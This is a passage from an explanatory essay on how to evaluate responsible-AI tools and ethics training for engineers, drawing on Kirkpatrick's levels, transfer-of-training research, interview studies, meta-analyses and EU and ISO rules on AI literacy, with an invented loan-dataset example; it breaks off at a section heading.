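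Another gap is that a tool may fit into existing work without changing it. The developers wanted busy practitioners to pick up their tools quickly, and one publication promised that users would need to write "little or no code". But Berman and colleagues point out that people build RAI tools because the usual ways of working do not produce fair or transparent systems. A ten-minute dataset form is easy to fit into a schedule, but finding out who is missing from the loan data could take a week, and somebody has to approve that time.

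Developers still have good reason to care about convenience, since a tool that nobody adopts cannot be effective. Berman and colleagues accept this and want evaluations of effectiveness to supplement usability studies.

The evaluators also described their tests as "realistic" or "real world" without explaining which parts of the world they had reproduced. Many used the same few public datasets, including one from the 1994 US census and one on German borrowers. They often recruited participants through their own contacts, and in four publications all the participants came from the evaluators' own technology company. These participants may know far more about AI ethics, or care more about it, than the average user.

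Participants who explore a well-known public dataset also do not have to find out where it came from, which is much of the work of documenting a new one. Berman and colleagues would prefer evaluators to drop the phrase "real world" and claim only that a tool works for a particular practice in a particular setting.

Finally, most of the tests had one person using the tool alone. One study simulated a team by asking each participant to act as its decision-maker and giving them an analysis supposedly written by a colleague. This kept the task manageable but left out the argument that might follow in a real team. At work, the person who finds that a model treats two groups differently often cannot delay the release and has to persuade someone who can.

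Berman and colleagues note that social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic may have made it more common to test participants alone. Testing them alone also affects what evaluators conclude. When a participant misused a tool, evaluators tended to blame its design rather than a lack of instruction or support, though a colleague might have quickly cleared up the mistake.

### A theory of change for dataset documentation

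To close these gaps, Berman and colleagues ask evaluators to begin with a theory of change, which states the sequence of causal steps by which they expect a tool to reach its goal. Their example is a standard way of documenting datasets. The theory is that if the documentation's creators record a dataset's relevant characteristics, and practitioners review the documentation before deciding to use the dataset, they will train models only on data that suits the task.

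At the firm with the loan data, the first condition is about the team that assembled the records, and the second is about the team that finds them later. The table of levels had no row for this second step.

The sequence still lacks a step in which teams act on what they read. The second team might read the warning and use the data anyway, because it has no other data and a customer is waiting. Berman and colleagues mention the lack of alternative datasets, but as a possible confounder. The evaluator would do better to add this step as a condition and check it separately.

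An invented example shows why the separate steps matter. Suppose that 100 projects a year would misuse a dataset if nobody warned them. Before the workshop, the form includes the relevant warning in 40 of these cases. The second team reads the form in half of those 40 cases, and changes its plan half the times it reads it. The forms therefore prevent 10 misuses, leaving 90. Now suppose the workshop doubles the number of forms with the right warning to 80, and nothing else changes. The forms then prevent 20 misuses, leaving 80. This is a large improvement in behaviour but a small one in results. The firm could have achieved the same reduction without the workshop by getting every team to read the existing forms.

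A theory of change also helps the evaluator think of confounders. Berman and colleagues include the expertise and life experience of the people who write the documentation among them. If the firm sends its most experienced teams to the workshop first, their forms may be better than other teams' for that reason alone. Alternative datasets are another confounder, at the other end of the sequence. If a good dataset on rejected applicants comes onto the market that year, misuse of the loan data may fall even if nobody reads a form.

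The Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, on evaluating social programmes, points out that evaluators who check each step can report a breakdown early, before they spend money on measuring long-term outcomes. When they cannot randomly assign people to a programme, evidence that each expected step took place allows a "reasonable approximation of causal explanation".

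The approximation works better for rejecting an explanation than for confirming one. If misuse falls but the data store's records show that no second team opened a form, the forms cannot be the reason. If every step goes as expected, the workshop becomes a more plausible cause, but the new head of data could have produced the same pattern by telling one group of teams to write better forms and the other to read them. Only a comparison with similar teams that had the same boss but no workshop would distinguish between the two possible causes.

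### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how strongly a study supports the claim that the intervention caused the effect. External validity is how far its findings hold for other people and places. Berman and colleagues again use the example of dataset documentation to explain that evaluators who improve one often weaken the other.

An evaluator who puts internal validity first might bring practitioners into a laboratory and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups examine the same dataset, but only one uses the documentation template. Random assignment spreads expertise across the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the template. But the participants follow prompts, work on an example and have no customer waiting, so the finding may not hold in an office.

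An evaluator who puts external validity first might instead follow teams in several companies for a year as they document their own data. If she chooses the companies well, her findings will apply widely. But she will find it much harder to identify what caused the results, because managers change, products get cancelled, and engineers who move from teams that use the template to teams that don't take the habit with them. Experimenters also usually assume that what they are testing stays the same, but developers update software continually, so the tool itself may change halfway through.

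Berman and colleagues do not think these difficulties are unique to AI. Education researchers run experiments in schools despite pupils switching classes, new government policies and teachers' strikes. An AI company could likewise randomly choose whole teams to use a tool, though it may have too few teams to get a clear answer.

Evaluators can ease the trade-off by making narrower claims. It takes less evidence to show that a template helped data scientists at one large American company than to show that it helps data scientists in general. Evaluators should also describe their participants and settings in enough detail for readers elsewhere to judge whether their workplaces are similar.

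Splitting the evaluation into steps also lets the evaluator choose a suitable study for each one. A laboratory experiment can reasonably test whether the template helps people notice that a dataset omits rejected applicants. It can't show whether teams open the forms, so the evaluator needs the data store's records for that. Interviews with teams that read a warning but didn't act on it could reveal why. None of these studies would establish that the template is effective, but together they would show where it was likely to fail.

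### Indicators of effective use and shared standards

Berman and colleagues concede that an evaluator may be unable to deal with every confounder. In that case, they suggest looking for indicators of effective use instead of trying to establish whether the tool is effective overall. The evaluator would watch teams use the tool at work and record the conditions under which they use it well, such as the company's culture or its approach to risk. These factors would confound an experiment, but recording them may help other companies judge whether the tool would work for them.

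An evaluator could start with Holton's list of factors. Factors such as supervisors' opposition and the opportunity to use what one has learned are as likely to matter for a documentation template as for a course.

The weakness of this fallback is that someone has to show that the indicators correlate with effectiveness. If an evaluator chooses managers' support as an indicator because well-supported teams write more forms, she has only shown that support correlates with more forms. She still doesn't know whether those teams misuse less data, and she turned to indicators because she couldn't find that out. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to identify the indicators rigorously and find valid ways to measure them. Software engineers have tried something similar by measuring how capable a company's development process is, and that took work across the whole field.

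Berman and colleagues do not expect individual developers of responsible AI tools to fix evaluation by themselves, because they have little money for it and some work for companies that discourage it. Developers also lack accepted measures and an agreed idea of what a control group would be.

There is a partial remedy in education. The research arm of the US Department of Education created the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses evaluations of curricula and other teaching programmes by common standards and publishes its findings for teachers and policymakers. It judges the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the effect. Berman and colleagues would like comparable norms for responsible AI. They also point to the World Bank's funds for evaluating development projects, and to the Open Science Framework, where researchers can register a hypothesis before running an experiment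 so that they cannot invent one to fit the data.

A clearinghouse for responsible AI would have had very little to assess in 2022, because two publications out of 37 offered direct evidence on effectiveness. Common reporting standards would be more useful at first. If evaluators had to state their theory of change, who took part and which confounders they could not rule out, readers could at least compare the evaluations.

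Standards can also narrow what people look for. Berman and colleagues cite critics in education who complain that an obsession with measured learning outcomes rewards skill at taking tests. A standard count of completed dataset forms would similarly reward skill at filling in forms. Evaluators could also record changes that nobody predicted, including unwelcome ones, and involve the people a system affects in deciding what counts as effective. For the loan data, those people include applicants who never see the form but may lose a loan because a team ignored it.

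### Tools that change behaviour without teaching

Automatic checks in release software are hard to reconcile with a fixed order of levels, and a compulsory form is harder still. Suppose the firm's release system blocks every model until the team has completed a form for the data behind it. The share of datasets with a form could go from 40 to 100 per cent in a week. Behaviour would have changed even though the engineers had learned nothing more about the limits of data and some had reacted to the new rule with resentment.

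Kirkpatrick's claim that behaviour cannot change without learning is therefore false as a general rule. Counting the engineers' knowledge that the form is now compulsory as learning would make the claim impossible to disprove, and no test of knowledge before and after the change would detect that kind of learning.

A better reply is to give up the claim and keep the headings as a checklist. The evaluator decides for each of the four levels whether the tool should change anything there. For the release block, she writes "no change expected" under learning and moves on to behaviour. If she left the space empty, a reader could not tell whether the tool was never meant to teach or nobody had checked. She can also rename the levels. "Application" suits a tool better than "behaviour", and Phillips explained in the interview with Stoel that he had made that change because technology groups related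 to the word better.

Kirkpatrick Partners reasonably warns against treating the levels as a checklist, since people may stop thinking once they have filled in every box. This is a reason to add a theory of change, which can explain why behaviour change stalled. The list is still worth keeping because it shows which evidence is missing.

Learning also matters again once the task needs judgement. The release system can check that a team has filled in every box, but it cannot easily check that the answers are true or useful. To write that the loan data omits rejected applicants, somebody has to know this and see why it would matter to a later user. Similarly, in one publication that Berman and colleagues studied, an automated tool saved users time compared with an interactive one, but it might also leave them with less understanding because they explored less for themselves. Learning can also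 follow behaviour, if a team that has had to fill in twenty forms gradually gets better at spotting what is missing from its data.

The firm could find out which of these has happened by having experts rate the forms. If every dataset now has a form but no more datasets carry an accurate warning than before, the block has only added paperwork, and the firm would have a reason to try the workshop.

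## The case that the organisation, not the trained engineer, should be evaluated

The workshop may not help either, if the engineers already know what belongs on the form. Suppose the experts who rate the forms talk to the team that assembled the loan data. The team immediately tells them that the records leave out the applicants the bank turned down. It left this warning off the form because describing those applicants properly would have taken a week, the release was due, and the last colleague to delay a release got a poor annual review. The evaluator would not learn about the deadline or the annual review from a test or from the forms. Researchers who interview engineers have often heard similar complaints, and some conclude that evaluators should examine the organisation instead of the people it sends on courses.

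### Awareness without agency

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, make this argument most directly. They interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They analysed the interviews using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. They found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency": engineers recognise the harm their systems could do and often want to prevent it, but their concerns do not shape what the company builds.

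The engineers readily named problems such as unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), which announced the study. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. One participant considered all the concerns valid but said "none of them get raised".

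Vlasceanu and colleagues trace this to five mechanisms. Engineers who work far from the end users feel less responsible for what happens to them. Companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes. Leaders reward speed over rigour. Commercial pressure gradually weakens ethical motivation. Companies also ask engineers to make ethical judgements they have no training for.

Together, these conditions produce what the researchers call "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals ethical commitment without consistently acting on it. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates training by counting attendance or completed forms.

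The study's conclusion about training is stronger than its evidence. Vlasceanu and colleagues write that "giving engineers more ethics training will not fix this", but they did not compare engineers who had taken a course with engineers who had not. Their fifth mechanism is that engineers lack the training to make ethical judgements, and the obvious remedy for that is more training. The two claims are compatible only if awareness and skill are different. An engineer may know that a model can treat two groups unfairly, yet not know how many people from each group she needs to test, or what to do when two measures of fairness conflict. Kirkpatrick's second level covers both awareness and skill, so an evaluator who tests only for awareness could wrongly conclude that the engineers have nothing left to learn.

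Vlasceanu and colleagues also report that their central finding held for all participants, whatever their experience, employer or speciality. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because grounded theory researchers look for a central category that accounts for as much of the material as possible. The team now plans a larger survey of engineers to test the findings.

### Earlier interviews with ethics staff and engineers

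The complaint predates this study. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 industry practitioners working on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, that accountability for decisions was often unclear, and that incentives did not favour the work.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, followed by 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Managers set goals by metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade product teams. Workers who raised problems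 anyway took a considerable personal risk.

Engineers outside the ethics teams reported similar limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do about these concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. Widder and colleagues recommend that ethics interventions help people build the collective power to solve problems, as well as identify them. Evaluating such an intervention would require checking whether engineers had gained any say over releases, which none of the measures in the table of levels covers.

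These studies agree, but they drew partly on the same group, ethics workers. Only four of the 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues were with people who worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Ethics workers have to persuade other teams to change their plans, so they are well placed to notice resistance, but less so to judge whether those teams understood the problem and set it aside or never understood it.

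*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) sums up earlier research in which practitioners knew that ethical issues existed but had no practical way to connect that knowledge to their daily technical work. It attributes part of this difficulty to dispersed knowledge. At the firm with the loan data, one team knows that rejected applicants are missing from the data, and another knows that its model will judge every new applicant, but nobody knows both facts. More authority would not help either team, because neither knows of anything to object to. Training one team would not help much either, unless it led that team to tell the other what it knew.

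### Baldwin and Ford's model of transfer

Work psychologists described the workplace's part in training long before these interviews. In *Transfer of Training*, Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford (1988) reviewed the research on why people do or do not use what they learn, and arranged the influences into a model with three inputs. The first is the trainee's ability, personality and motivation. The second is the design of the training, including its content, its sequence and learning principles such as practice on varied examples. The third is the work environment, which includes support from supervisors and colleagues and opportunities to use the new skill.

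The trainee's characteristics, the design of the training and the work environment all affect how much people learn and retain. The design affects transfer only through learning, but the other two also affect it directly, however well the person learned the material.

The model helps an evaluator interpret cases where training goes well but behaviour does not change. The workplace is not necessarily to blame, because high scores on the day of the workshop do not show that people still had the skill when they needed it. The firm could retest its data teams after three months, on a dataset they had not seen. If they failed, the course might have been too short or its examples too simple, but the workplace could still be at fault, because people forget skills they get no chance to practise.

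If the teams passed the retest but still wrote poor forms at work, the firm could compare teams under different managers. If only the teams whose managers allowed time for the forms wrote good ones, that would suggest the workplace was the cause. If all the teams wrote poor forms, the cause could be a lack of motivation or a rule or reward that affects the whole company. Herman, the foreman who answered every question correctly and ignored the answers at work, could have lacked motivation or been held back by his workplace.

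The model also makes it hard to tell whether a success is due to the course or the organisation. In an invented example, the firm tries the workshop with and without a day set aside for documenting each dataset, and measures the share of datasets whose forms carry an accurate warning.

| | No time set aside | A day set aside for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 20% | 30% |
| Workshop | 25% | 70% |

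The workshop adds 5 percentage points where teams have no time and 40 where they do. The extra day adds 10 points for untrained teams and 45 for trained ones. An evaluator who saw only the teams without time (the first column) would call the workshop nearly useless, and one who saw only the untrained teams (the first row) would see little benefit from the extra day. Together the workshop and the extra day raise the share by 50 points, compared with 15 for the sum of their separate effects. The other 35 points come from combining the two, and no calculation can divide them fairly between the trainer and the manager.

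The figures might be quite different in a real firm. If the engineers were already skilled, for instance, the extra day might account for nearly all of the effect, as Vlasceanu and colleagues would expect. But an evaluator would have to examine both the organisation and the course to find this out.

### What an evaluation of the organisation would examine

For the firm with the loan data, an evaluator might first check whether any project plans allow time for documentation. She could ask who has the authority to delay a release and when anyone last used it. She could find out what happened to each of the last twenty concerns that engineers raised. Promotion records might show whether careful testing ever helped anyone's career. The University of Manchester's account of the study similarly recommends looking at how engineers raise concerns, who must deal with them, and whether the company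 recognises and rewards testing and safety work.

Some of these measures are as easy to misread as a satisfaction score. If engineers believe that raising a concern will hurt their careers, a company with serious problems may have no concerns on file. Like incident counts, the number of reported concerns could also rise after an improvement, here because people have started to trust the process. The evaluator would learn more by asking engineers privately what concerns they had kept to themselves, although she would still depend on what they chose to tell her.

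Supporters of organisational evaluation need the same sort of causal evidence that Holton demanded of trainers, because favourable conditions are not themselves results. They need to show that more authority or more time leads to fewer unsuitable uses of data.

The organisation may also lack control over its own conditions. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI start-ups about the outside pressures they faced. They criticised ethics interventions that ask companies to change their technical practices without considering the organisations and institutions around them. In a start-up with six employees, for example, an investor may set the deadline. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* similarly argues that researchers often cannot influence whether military or surveillance systems use their work, however carefully they have thought about the ethics.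 An evaluation of the employer alone would miss both constraints, and would miss more where several firms share responsibility for one system.

### What the rules ask companies to show

Regulation could force companies to produce evidence about their workplaces, but the rules on training require much less. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act imposes an AI literacy duty on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. A company could hardly know whether it had met that duty without some idea of what its staff had learned.

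The EU weakened the duty in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They took effect on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Companies now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons: stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of company, and data indicated that it burdened smaller companies in particular. The preamble still calls literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

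According to *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, companies do not need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. The regulator recommends that they record the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, so that they can prove compliance. It also recommends regular evaluation, for example of whether a measure met its objectives, but the article does not require this.

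The Act defines AI literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding, which correspond to Kirkpatrick's Level 2. The records that the Bundesnetzagentur describes would show only that training took place, and not even Level 1, the trainees' reactions. A firm could keep complete records without asking its engineers what they thought of the course or checking whether they now write better forms. Article 4 therefore does not require evidence of changed practice, and since July 2026 it has not required a sufficient level of learning either.

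Other parts of the Act do concern practice. A model that judges whether people should get loans generally counts as high-risk, and its provider has to look for gaps in the training data whether or not its staff have been trained. This duty addresses the problem with the loan data much more directly than Article 4 does. But the Omnibus also postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, so of the two duties, only the literacy duty applies for now.

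ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation, is stricter about training. Clause 7.2, on competence, requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure they have it through education, training or experience. If the organisation acts to fill a gap, for example by running a workshop, it must evaluate whether this worked. It must also keep documents as evidence of competence.

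The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so an attendance list should not satisfy a careful auditor. A good score on a practical exercise, which is evidence of learning, might satisfy one. The clause does not prescribe a method of evaluation or require a comparison of people's work before and after the training. The standard also covers resources, responsibilities, authority and internal audits, so an auditor has grounds to ask whether the people responsible for data have the time and power to do their jobs, though she may still get only a document in reply.

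A company's documents are a poor guide to its practice when it ignores its own procedures. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the consultancy EY's finding that 47 per cent of AI decision-makers know their organisation has bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY sells advice on governance, so it benefits from alarming figures, and the percentage does not measure how often this happened or how serious it was. Even so, a company that has bypassed its governance process could show an auditor complete documentation of that process.

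Hiring may have moved in the same direction. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, found that jobs focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 per cent of responsible-technology roles in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical roles in compliance came to dominate. She concludes that the field has largely evaporated, but the percentage would also fall if companies kept every ethicist and hired many more compliance staff. We also can't tell from a job title whether its holder can stop a release.

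### What supporters of the four levels can reply

Supporters of Kirkpatrick's model can point out that required drivers already bring managers, rewards and monitoring into the plan, so an evaluator who follows the revised model would ask about the poor annual review. This answers the charge that the model ignores the workplace, but it helps less in a firm where nobody who plans the training can change the workplace. A training department can ask a head of product to move a deadline but cannot make her do it, and the department will probably still have to report how the course went.

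Support is also of little use to people who lack the skill. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI but often still lacked expertise, training and organisational support. An untrained team given a week to document the loan data might describe the spreadsheet's columns and never think about the people missing from it. Similarly, an engineer with a veto over releases could not use it well without being able to tell which releases to stop.

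Engineers may also care less than the interviews suggest. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges*, Cech followed 326 engineering students from four American colleges and found that they became less concerned about their ethical responsibilities during their degrees and did not regain that concern once they started work. She published the study in 2014, and it covers engineers in general, so it is weak evidence about people who build AI today. Its advantage over a single interview is that she could see the same people's attitudes change over time.

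Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, complicate both sides' arguments. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor-support organisations. Many had genuine ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions shaped which issues they recognised as ethical problems. A data engineer at the firm might regard the missing applicants as a technical limitation and never connect them with fairness. The organisation would then be part of the cause, as its critics maintain, but the engineer would not already know what was wrong.

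### How far interviews can settle the matter

Interviews are a good way to discover obstacles that nobody thought to measure. No test score or count of forms would have shown that people stay silent to protect their careers. When studies of ethics staff, ordinary engineers and start-up founders find related pressures over several years, it is reasonable to believe that they exist and that training evaluations should look for them.

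Interviews are a weaker guide to how much each obstacle matters. An engineer who says she lacked the authority to act may be describing her job accurately or excusing a choice. *Excuses, Excuses* discusses this difficulty as "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can point to someone else. It also finds evidence that AI developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but lack a professional community that could scrutinise their choices. An interviewer could check an engineer's account by talking to her manager and reading the messages they exchanged before the release. Interviews also miss any harm that participants never recognised as an ethical problem, so they will tend to overstate how much engineers know.

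Interviews alone also cannot show what would happen if the organisation changed. Deng and colleagues found that 106 of their 161 studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and that only two used controlled experiments. About 80 per cent included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The survey that Vlasceanu and colleagues plan could show how common the complaint is, but it would rely on engineers' own accounts of why they did not act. To find out whether the workplace was stopping them, a company would have to give some teams more time or authority without changing their training, then see whether their work changed.

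## Whether satisfaction and learning predict changed behaviour

Few companies will run a trial like that for every ethics course they buy. It takes months, and most companies already have comment sheets and test scores, which cost little to collect. If the people who rate a course highly or do well on its test are also the ones who later work differently, a company could rely on those measures and skip measuring Level 3. Work psychologists have checked whether this holds for workplace training in general, using studies that measured the same trainees at more than one level.

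### Correlations between the levels

Alliger and Janak (1989), in *Kirkpatrick's Levels of Training Criteria*, identified three assumptions behind the levels: that each level gives more information than the one before, that each causes the next, and that people who score high at one level also score high at the others. They checked the last two with a meta-analysis, pooling results from the only 12 studies they found that reported the correlations they needed. The correlations were modest on average, so a trainee's score at one level gave only limited help in predicting her score at another.

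Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, repeated the analysis with 34 studies and 111 correlations, and divided the first two levels more finely. Comment sheets often ask both whether trainees enjoyed a course and whether it will be useful in their jobs, so the researchers separated the two where they could. They split learning into knowledge straight after the course, knowledge some time later, and skill in a practice task such as a simulation.

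| What the evaluator measured | Average correlation with behaviour on the job | Number of correlations | Of 100 trainees in the top half on this measure, how many are in the top half for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.07 | 6 | 52 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.18 | 3 | 56 |
| Enjoyment and usefulness in one score | 0.21 | 9 | 57 |
| Knowledge straight after the course | 0.11 | 16 | 54 |
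| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 | 53 |
| Skill in a practice task | 0.18 | 7 | 56 |

The last column converts each correlation into the number of correct predictions out of 100, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would get 50 right. A firm that used enjoyment to predict which engineers would change how they work would do about as well as if it guessed. Perceived usefulness and practice tasks are a little better, but each accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation). Even a correlation of 0.5, far above any in the table, would get only 67 right.

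Enjoyment was no better at predicting learning. Its correlation with knowledge straight after the course was 0.02, so trainees who liked the course knew hardly any more than those who did not. Perceived usefulness had a higher correlation, 0.26. Enjoyment may predict learning poorly partly because trainees' reactions mainly reflect the characteristics of the training, as *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008) found, though trainees' anxiety and their motivation beforehand also play a part.

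Trainees' opinions about usefulness predicted behaviour better than tests of their knowledge, which Alliger and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that trainees answer with their workplace in mind. The engineer with the Friday deadline may learn everything in the workshop and get full marks, but the test doesn't measure what she knows about her job. If someone asks whether she will be able to use what she learned, she will think of the deadline and say no.

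This explanation is plausible, but the result it explains is shaky because the figure for usefulness comes from only three correlations. The firm should still ask about usefulness rather than enjoyment, since this takes no extra work. It could also ask again after one, three or six months, as Alliger and colleagues propose, when trainees no longer have to guess how useful the training will be. Even if the ratings are high, the firm should still look at the teams' forms.

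The meta-analysis provides little evidence about Level 4. The correlation between learning and results, 0.52, comes from only two studies, and the correlation between behaviour and results comes from one.

### Why learning can matter and still predict poorly

These correlations are consistent with Kirkpatrick's belief that behaviour cannot change without learning, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 engineers take a test after the workshop, and 90 pass. Ten of those who passed go on to write good dataset forms, and none of those who failed do. Learning was necessary for writing a good form, yet the correlation between passing the test and writing good forms is only 0.11, the same as the average for knowledge tests in the table.

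The example also shows how a test can be useful even though it predicts badly overall. The firm can be fairly sure that an engineer who failed will not write good forms, but it knows very little about an engineer who passed, since only one in nine of those who passed wrote good forms. Training departments, however, usually want to use passing scores as proof that the course succeeded.

Real data may not follow this pattern, and an average correlation is not enough to tell whether they do. The correlation might also be low because the test and the job involve different things. Alliger and colleagues rated how closely each measure matched the content of its course, and found an average correlation of 0.16 where both measures matched it closely, against 0.04 where only one did. Much of this difference may come from reaction measures, which made up most of the poor matches. Even so, a firm that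 tests engineers on definitions of fairness and then rates their dataset forms could easily find no relationship. To find out whether something at work is blocking transfer, it needs both measures to cover the same skill.

Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the weak correlation between knowledge and behaviour. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Alliger and colleagues report average reliabilities of 0.77 for knowledge tests and 0.86 for measures of behaviour, so the correction raises the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.14.

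Correlations also don't show whether the training worked. They compare trainees with one another, so they can help identify who will change but not how much people changed on average. If a workshop taught every engineer the same amount and everyone's forms improved, learning could not explain why some improved more than others, so there would be no correlation even though the workshop succeeded.

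In *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) pooled 397 results from 162 sources published between 1960 and 2000, leaving out studies that only tested a single group before and after training. The average effect was 0.63 standard deviations for learning and 0.62 for behaviour. An effect of 0.62 puts the average trained person ahead of about 73 per cent of untrained people, so workplace training seems to change what people do.

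The two averages are nearly equal, but they come largely from different studies of different courses, so they don't show that people go on to use whatever they learn. In the 17 studies that measured both learning and behaviour, the average effect fell by about a third, from 0.66 for learning to 0.44 for behaviour at work. Arthur and colleagues attribute such losses to fading skills, a lack of opportunity to use them, and workplaces that do not support their use.

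The effects on behaviour in those 17 studies also varied widely. Their standard deviation was 0.50, larger than the average of 0.44, so some courses probably changed behaviour very little. Almost all the results came from journal articles, and journals tend to publish successes over failures. A firm therefore cannot use that average to forecast the effect of its own workshop. Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010) found similar variation when they pooled 89 studies for *Transfer of Training*, and they complained that researchers still measured transfer inconsistently.

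Arthur and colleagues found that lectures teaching mental skills, such as problem solving, had an average effect on behaviour of 0.71 across ten results. Lectures have a reputation for being boring, so this finding is a reason not to choose a course by how much people enjoy it.

SIOP's *Training* (2018), a teaching text from the American society of work psychologists, advises choosing the measure that matters most to the programme and the organisation. This makes sense because the levels are only weakly correlated. A firm that wants better dataset forms, for example, should check the quality of those forms.

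### Practitioners who know the issues but misread the tools

Research on responsible AI provides very little data for calculating such correlations. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed involved watching practitioners at work and asking them about what they were doing. But the review does track what practitioners have known and done over several years, which gives a rough picture of how awareness relates to practice.

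Deng and colleagues began with 45 studies they already knew. They searched databases in computing and other fields, then followed citations until they found no new studies. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that had collected evidence from people working on AI in industry. The earliest appeared in 2019 and the latest in August 2025. Two of the researchers took structured notes on the studies, and the whole team helped sort the notes into themes.

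They also separate awareness, knowledge and attitudes, which Kirkpatrick's second level combines. Awareness is recognising that an issue such as fairness exists and matters to the organisation. Knowledge is having the skills to deal with it. Attitudes are how much people value it when it competes with other goals, such as releasing a product quickly.

Awareness has clearly risen. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In more recent studies, even people with no formal responsibility for ethics can explain why it matters. Some of the change may reflect who took part. A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found more concern about fairness than Holstein and colleagues did in 2019, but the two teams recruited different people in different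 ways. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Ethics courses account for little of practitioners' awareness of AI ethics. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often said they first became aware of it through company policies and public debate, and those in Europe often mentioned the EU's privacy law. An evaluator who measured awareness before and after a course might therefore have recorded a rise that would have happened anyway.

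Tool use has also risen. Before 2022, few practitioners knew toolkits such as Fairlearn. Since 2023, researchers have met many who routinely use them and adapt them to their own products. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners often lack the expertise to do responsible AI work well, even when it is their job.

Some of the mistakes are serious. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists using interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model's output. The data scientists trusted the tools' charts without fully understanding them, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. In an earlier study by Deng, from 2022, participants tried to make a model fairer by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This rarely works, because other columns, such as occupation or working hours, can reveal much the same information. It also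 makes it harder to check whether the model treats men and women differently.

Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit, whether or not it suited the task, and then used the measures they had picked to justify the model. This can easily mislead. For example, a hypothetical loan model assesses 100 men, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 women, of whom 40 would repay. It approves 60 men, 54 of whom would repay, and 40 women, 36 of whom would repay. "Equal opportunity" compares approval rates among people who would repay, which are 90 per cent for both sexes. "Disparate impact" compares approval rates among all applicants, which are 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. The team could truthfully report that its model had passed a fairness test. To know whether it was the right test, the team would have to understand what each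 one measures and which kind of inequality matters for loans. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners who want to use fairness toolkits often do not understand the difference between these two measures.

All of these people knew about the problem and had started to act on it. A firm that counted how often its teams opened a toolkit would record each case as changed behaviour. But the practitioners still lacked knowledge, which further training could supply. That training would have to teach them how to choose and interpret measures, since most practitioners already know that bias exists.

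Generative AI has made this harder. A model that approves or rejects loans has two possible outputs, while a chatbot has countless ones, and it may be unclear which groups they affect. Practitioners struggle to define a fair output. Someone who learned to test loan models a few years ago could have passed every exam at the time and still be unprepared for her current job.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are, because the 120 papers are not a sample of practitioners and many of them rely on interviews. Neither interviews nor a survey asking the data scientists about their skills would have revealed the misread charts, since they were confident that they had understood them.

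### How courses test what people have learned

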